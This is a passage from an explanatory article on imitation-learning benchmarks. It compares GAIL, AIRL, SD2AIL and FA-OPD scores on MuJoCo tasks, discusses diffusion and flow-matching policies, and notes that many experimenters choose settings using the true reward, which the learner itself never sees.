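The comparison may also understate how well GAIL can perform. Arulkumaran and Lillrank gave it AIRL's reward formula and left out the absorbing state, which they thought mattered mainly for tasks with a goal to reach. In Wang's tests, this combination failed on Hopper, apparently because the robot learned to end the episode quickly. GAIL's score of 13 on Hopper looks like the same problem. The optimiser, PPO, also limited the results. On Walker2D, it reached less than half the demonstrations' return even when it trained on the true reward, so methods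 that relied on it were unlikely to do well.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

On the standard MuJoCo tasks, recent adversarial methods need only one complete demonstration. Among the highest scoring is SD2AIL, Pengcheng Li and colleagues' method, which adds artificial expert pairs from a diffusion model. Its best returns from a single demonstration were 5,345 on Ant, where the expert scored 4,228, 3,441 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,402, and 5,743 on Walker. It also beat the expert on HalfCheetah, and needed only about 180,000 steps of practice there and 210,000 on Hopper. The returns are the highest points on learning curves averaged over five training runs.

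The SD2AIL paper describes its demonstrations as human, but they almost certainly come from a program, because their score of 4,228 on Ant is exactly that of Ho and Ermon's TRPO expert.

These scores leave little room for better imitation. On Ant, the learner's return is 26 per cent above the expert's, so it is not copying the expert exactly. Since cloning with weight decay also nearly matches the expert from one complete run, these tasks now barely distinguish between good methods.

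Cloning methods have changed too. Suppose half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. A simple cloned policy may average the two and drive straight into the obstacle. *Diffusion policies* avoid this by refining random noise step by step into one of the expert's actions, so they can represent both choices. *Flow matching* similarly learns to move a random starting point smoothly towards an action.

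In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such policies fit the recorded actions better but still have cloning's basic weakness, because they train only on the expert's states and receive no correction in the states they reach themselves. Their method, FA-OPD, combines cloning and adversarial imitation. It trains a flow-matching teacher model on the demonstrations and uses it to guide a small, fast student policy as the student practises.

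The teacher acts as a discriminator. It measures how badly a state-action pair fits the expert's data and the student's data, and combines the two errors into D. With errors of 0.1 and 0.3 respectively and the paper's setting, D is 0.88. The student's reward is AIRL's formula applied to this D. The teacher also proposes an expert-like action in each state the student visits, and the student learns to move its own action towards that proposal. This resembles DAgger, but with a model learned from the recordings in place of the expert.

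On six benchmarks in navigation, manipulation and locomotion, FA-OPD beat strong competing methods, by a larger margin when the demonstrations were few or noisy. Neither the reward nor the proposed actions worked nearly as well alone. The result therefore supports practising after cloning, but it does not show that adversarial rewards are enough by themselves. Wan and colleagues say that a learned reward can be unreliable far from the demonstrations, and that the proposed actions keep the student close to them.

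More expressive policies can also be more sensitive to noise. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) tested three kinds of cloning on a simulated arm that picks up an object. All three performed poorly with noisy demonstrations, and the noise hurt a diffusion policy more than plain cloning. A model flexible enough to represent several ways of passing an obstacle can presumably represent the noise as well.

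Many roboticists still rely on cloning, however. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that learning from recorded human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not. When a policy fails, the survey advises checking the coverage of the data, the number of past steps the policy receives as input, the number of actions it commits to at once, the training choices and any differences between training and use before blaming supervised learning itself.

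### Using the true reward to choose settings

The MuJoCo and PyBullet scores all measure the policy's return under the task's own reward, in the environment where the learner trained or the expert made the recordings. The learner has no access to this reward, but many experimenters use it to choose which settings to report. Arulkumaran and Lillrank used the true return to guide each method's 20 attempts. Orsini and colleagues used it to rank their agents. Picking the highest point on a learning curve, as in the SD2AIL results, also requires it.

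Someone with only demonstrations can't use the true reward to choose a method's settings. The scores therefore show what a method can achieve with good settings, which favours methods that are sensitive to them. Hussenot and colleagues have studied how to choose settings without access to the reward. For behavioural cloning, a simple substitute is the error on held-out demonstrations, though a policy with a low error there can still fail when it acts in the environment.

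The score also doesn't measure whether a method has learned the right reward. Cloning never learns a reward, and ValueDICE trains its policy without an explicit one, yet both appear in the same comparisons as AIRL. Orsini and colleagues tested the two parts of AIRL's discriminator that exist to recover a reusable reward. The shaping term made little difference to the return. The term with the policy's own action probabilities lowered the return considerably, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. An engineer who tuned AIRL for the highest return would probably remove the action-probability term and see no reason to keep the shaping term.
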